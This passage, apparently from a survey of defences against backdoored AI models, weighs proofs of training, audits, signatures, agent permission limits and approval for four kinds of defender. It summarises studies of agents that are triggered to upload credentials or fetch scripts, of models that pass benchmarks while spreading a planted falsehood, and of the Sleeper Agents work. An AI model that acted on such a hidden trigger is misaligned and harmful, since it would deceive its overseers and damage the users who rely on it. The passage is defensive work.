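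The recipient can check such a proof in seconds or less, but producing it is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report proof times of 122 to 249 seconds per training step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Those times are for a light form of fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed. At that speed, proving 3,000 steps, the number Zhan and colleagues' developer used, would take four to nine days. Proving full training is much harder. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say it takes too much computation to be practical for large language models, and cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier.

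Cheaper evidence requires more trust. Xia and colleagues compare three alternatives:

- Trusted hardware is fast, but the bank has to trust its manufacturer and the software that protects the computation.
- Several providers can repeat the training and resolve any disagreement, which works if at least one is honest but multiplies the computation.
- An auditor can replay parts of the run from saved copies of the model, which is cheap but gives only statistical evidence. If the auditor reuses Snoogle's random numbers, the replay will also reproduce any backdoor hidden in them.

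None of these methods stops a data contributor from poisoning the data. If the approved data contain poison, the proof shows that the supplier faithfully trained the model on them. The same is true if Snoogle chose the data and poisoned them itself, or if the approved starting model already had a backdoor.

Liang and colleagues propose a proof that needs less computation, which certifies how a finished model performs instead of how the supplier trained it. The supplier first commits to the weights cryptographically, so that it can't change them later. The auditor chooses the test inputs only after that, so the supplier can't tune the model to them. The supplier then proves the model's results on those inputs. For the main operations, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The test will reveal a backdoor only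 if the auditor happens to include the trigger and recognises the result.

Comparing a model with its declared base takes much less effort, and works best against an insider or supplier who has made a few large changes to the weights. Zeng and colleagues recommend that sites which distribute models show each model's origin and audit status before anyone downloads it. The publisher can sign a record of the base model and later changes, so that recipients can check who signed the file and whether anyone has altered it since.

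Like a checksum, however, a signature can't show that the file was safe when the publisher signed it, and neither can normal test scores. Zeng and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers edited the language model GPT-J-6B to repeat a falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

### Limiting what the model may do

Some controls work without any knowledge of the model. The bank may never learn whether Snoogle's classifier has a backdoor, but it can decide that no loan above a certain size goes out without a loan officer's approval. For agents, Zeng and colleagues make the general point that the damage is limited by the agent's permissions. They recommend that users:

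- keep credentials, sensitive files and production systems out of an agent's reach unless it needs them;
- log its commands, file changes and network connections;
- require approval before it runs commands, changes files or sends data outside.

They also advise companies that sell agent platforms to test those platforms with backdoored models. Testing only with malicious instructions hidden in text is not enough, because a backdoor can respond to text that contains no instruction.

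Restricting an agent's permissions can work whether or not the defender knows the trigger, because the agent still has to carry out the target behaviour. An agent that can't contact unfamiliar websites can't fetch the script in Hu and colleagues' attack, and one without access to credentials can't upload them in Zhan and colleagues' attack. Hu and colleagues consider such controls especially useful when the trigger is an ordinary file path, because filtering out such paths would stop the agent from doing its job.

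Approval is harder to sustain. If an agent issues 1,000 commands a day and a person spends ten seconds on each, the reviews take nearly three hours. People who approve hundreds of harmless commands may also stop reading them. Reserving approval for actions that could do serious damage makes more sense. Logs take less attention, but they mainly help people find and limit the damage afterwards.

These controls do little to prevent harm from actions the agent is supposed to take. The loan classifier has to approve loans, and a coding agent has to write code. A reviewer might notice a command that sends a file to an unknown address but could easily miss a subtle vulnerability in a long program. In *Sleeper Agents*, the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and the model would have needed no unusual permission to insert them.

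Changing the software around the model offers some protection, because agent programs accept commands in different formats and ignore anything else, but this protection isn't dependable. Zeng and colleagues prepared a backdoor for a range of formats and tested it on recorded tasks. It predicted the complete malicious command 74.8 and 26.2 per cent of the time for two programs whose formats it had been prepared for, and 40.0 per cent for one with an unfamiliar format.

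### Four defenders

Users of hosted models depend most on permissions and approval, since they can't change the weights or confirm which model answered. Xia and colleagues note that a provider could secretly serve a smaller model than the one it advertises. A proof could tie each answer to a model the provider had committed to, so the provider couldn't pass an audit with one model and then serve another. The proof would not show whether the committed model had a backdoor. One early system took nearly 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, but Xia and colleagues list a commercial system that handles 53 tokens per second with a 31-billion-parameter model.

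The table compares this user with three other defenders.

| Defender | What it can see | Defences this permits | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer on public data | All the records, the whole training run, the weights, and every input while it runs the model | Screening the data, dropping a suspect source and retraining, pruning, monitoring inputs, limiting permissions | A few poisoned documents pass the filters, and the backdoor survives clean training |
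| Customer of a training service | The finished model, any data it supplied, and whatever records or proofs the service provides | Supplying the random numbers, requiring proof of training, retraining or pruning if it receives the weights, checking inputs, reviewing important decisions | The service chose the data or algorithm, or prepared the backdoor for later training; there may be no clean base model |
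| Downloader of open weights | The weights and activations, the declared base model and any signature; usually not the training data | Comparing the model with its base, scanning the weights, retraining, pruning, monitoring inputs, limiting permissions | The base was already poisoned, the publisher is dishonest, or the backdoor survives treatment |
| User of a hosted model | Its own inputs and the outputs, sometimes with probabilities | Testing outputs, filtering inputs, limiting permissions, keeping logs, approving consequential actions | The provider can change the model at any time, and a backdoor can do harm through permitted actions |
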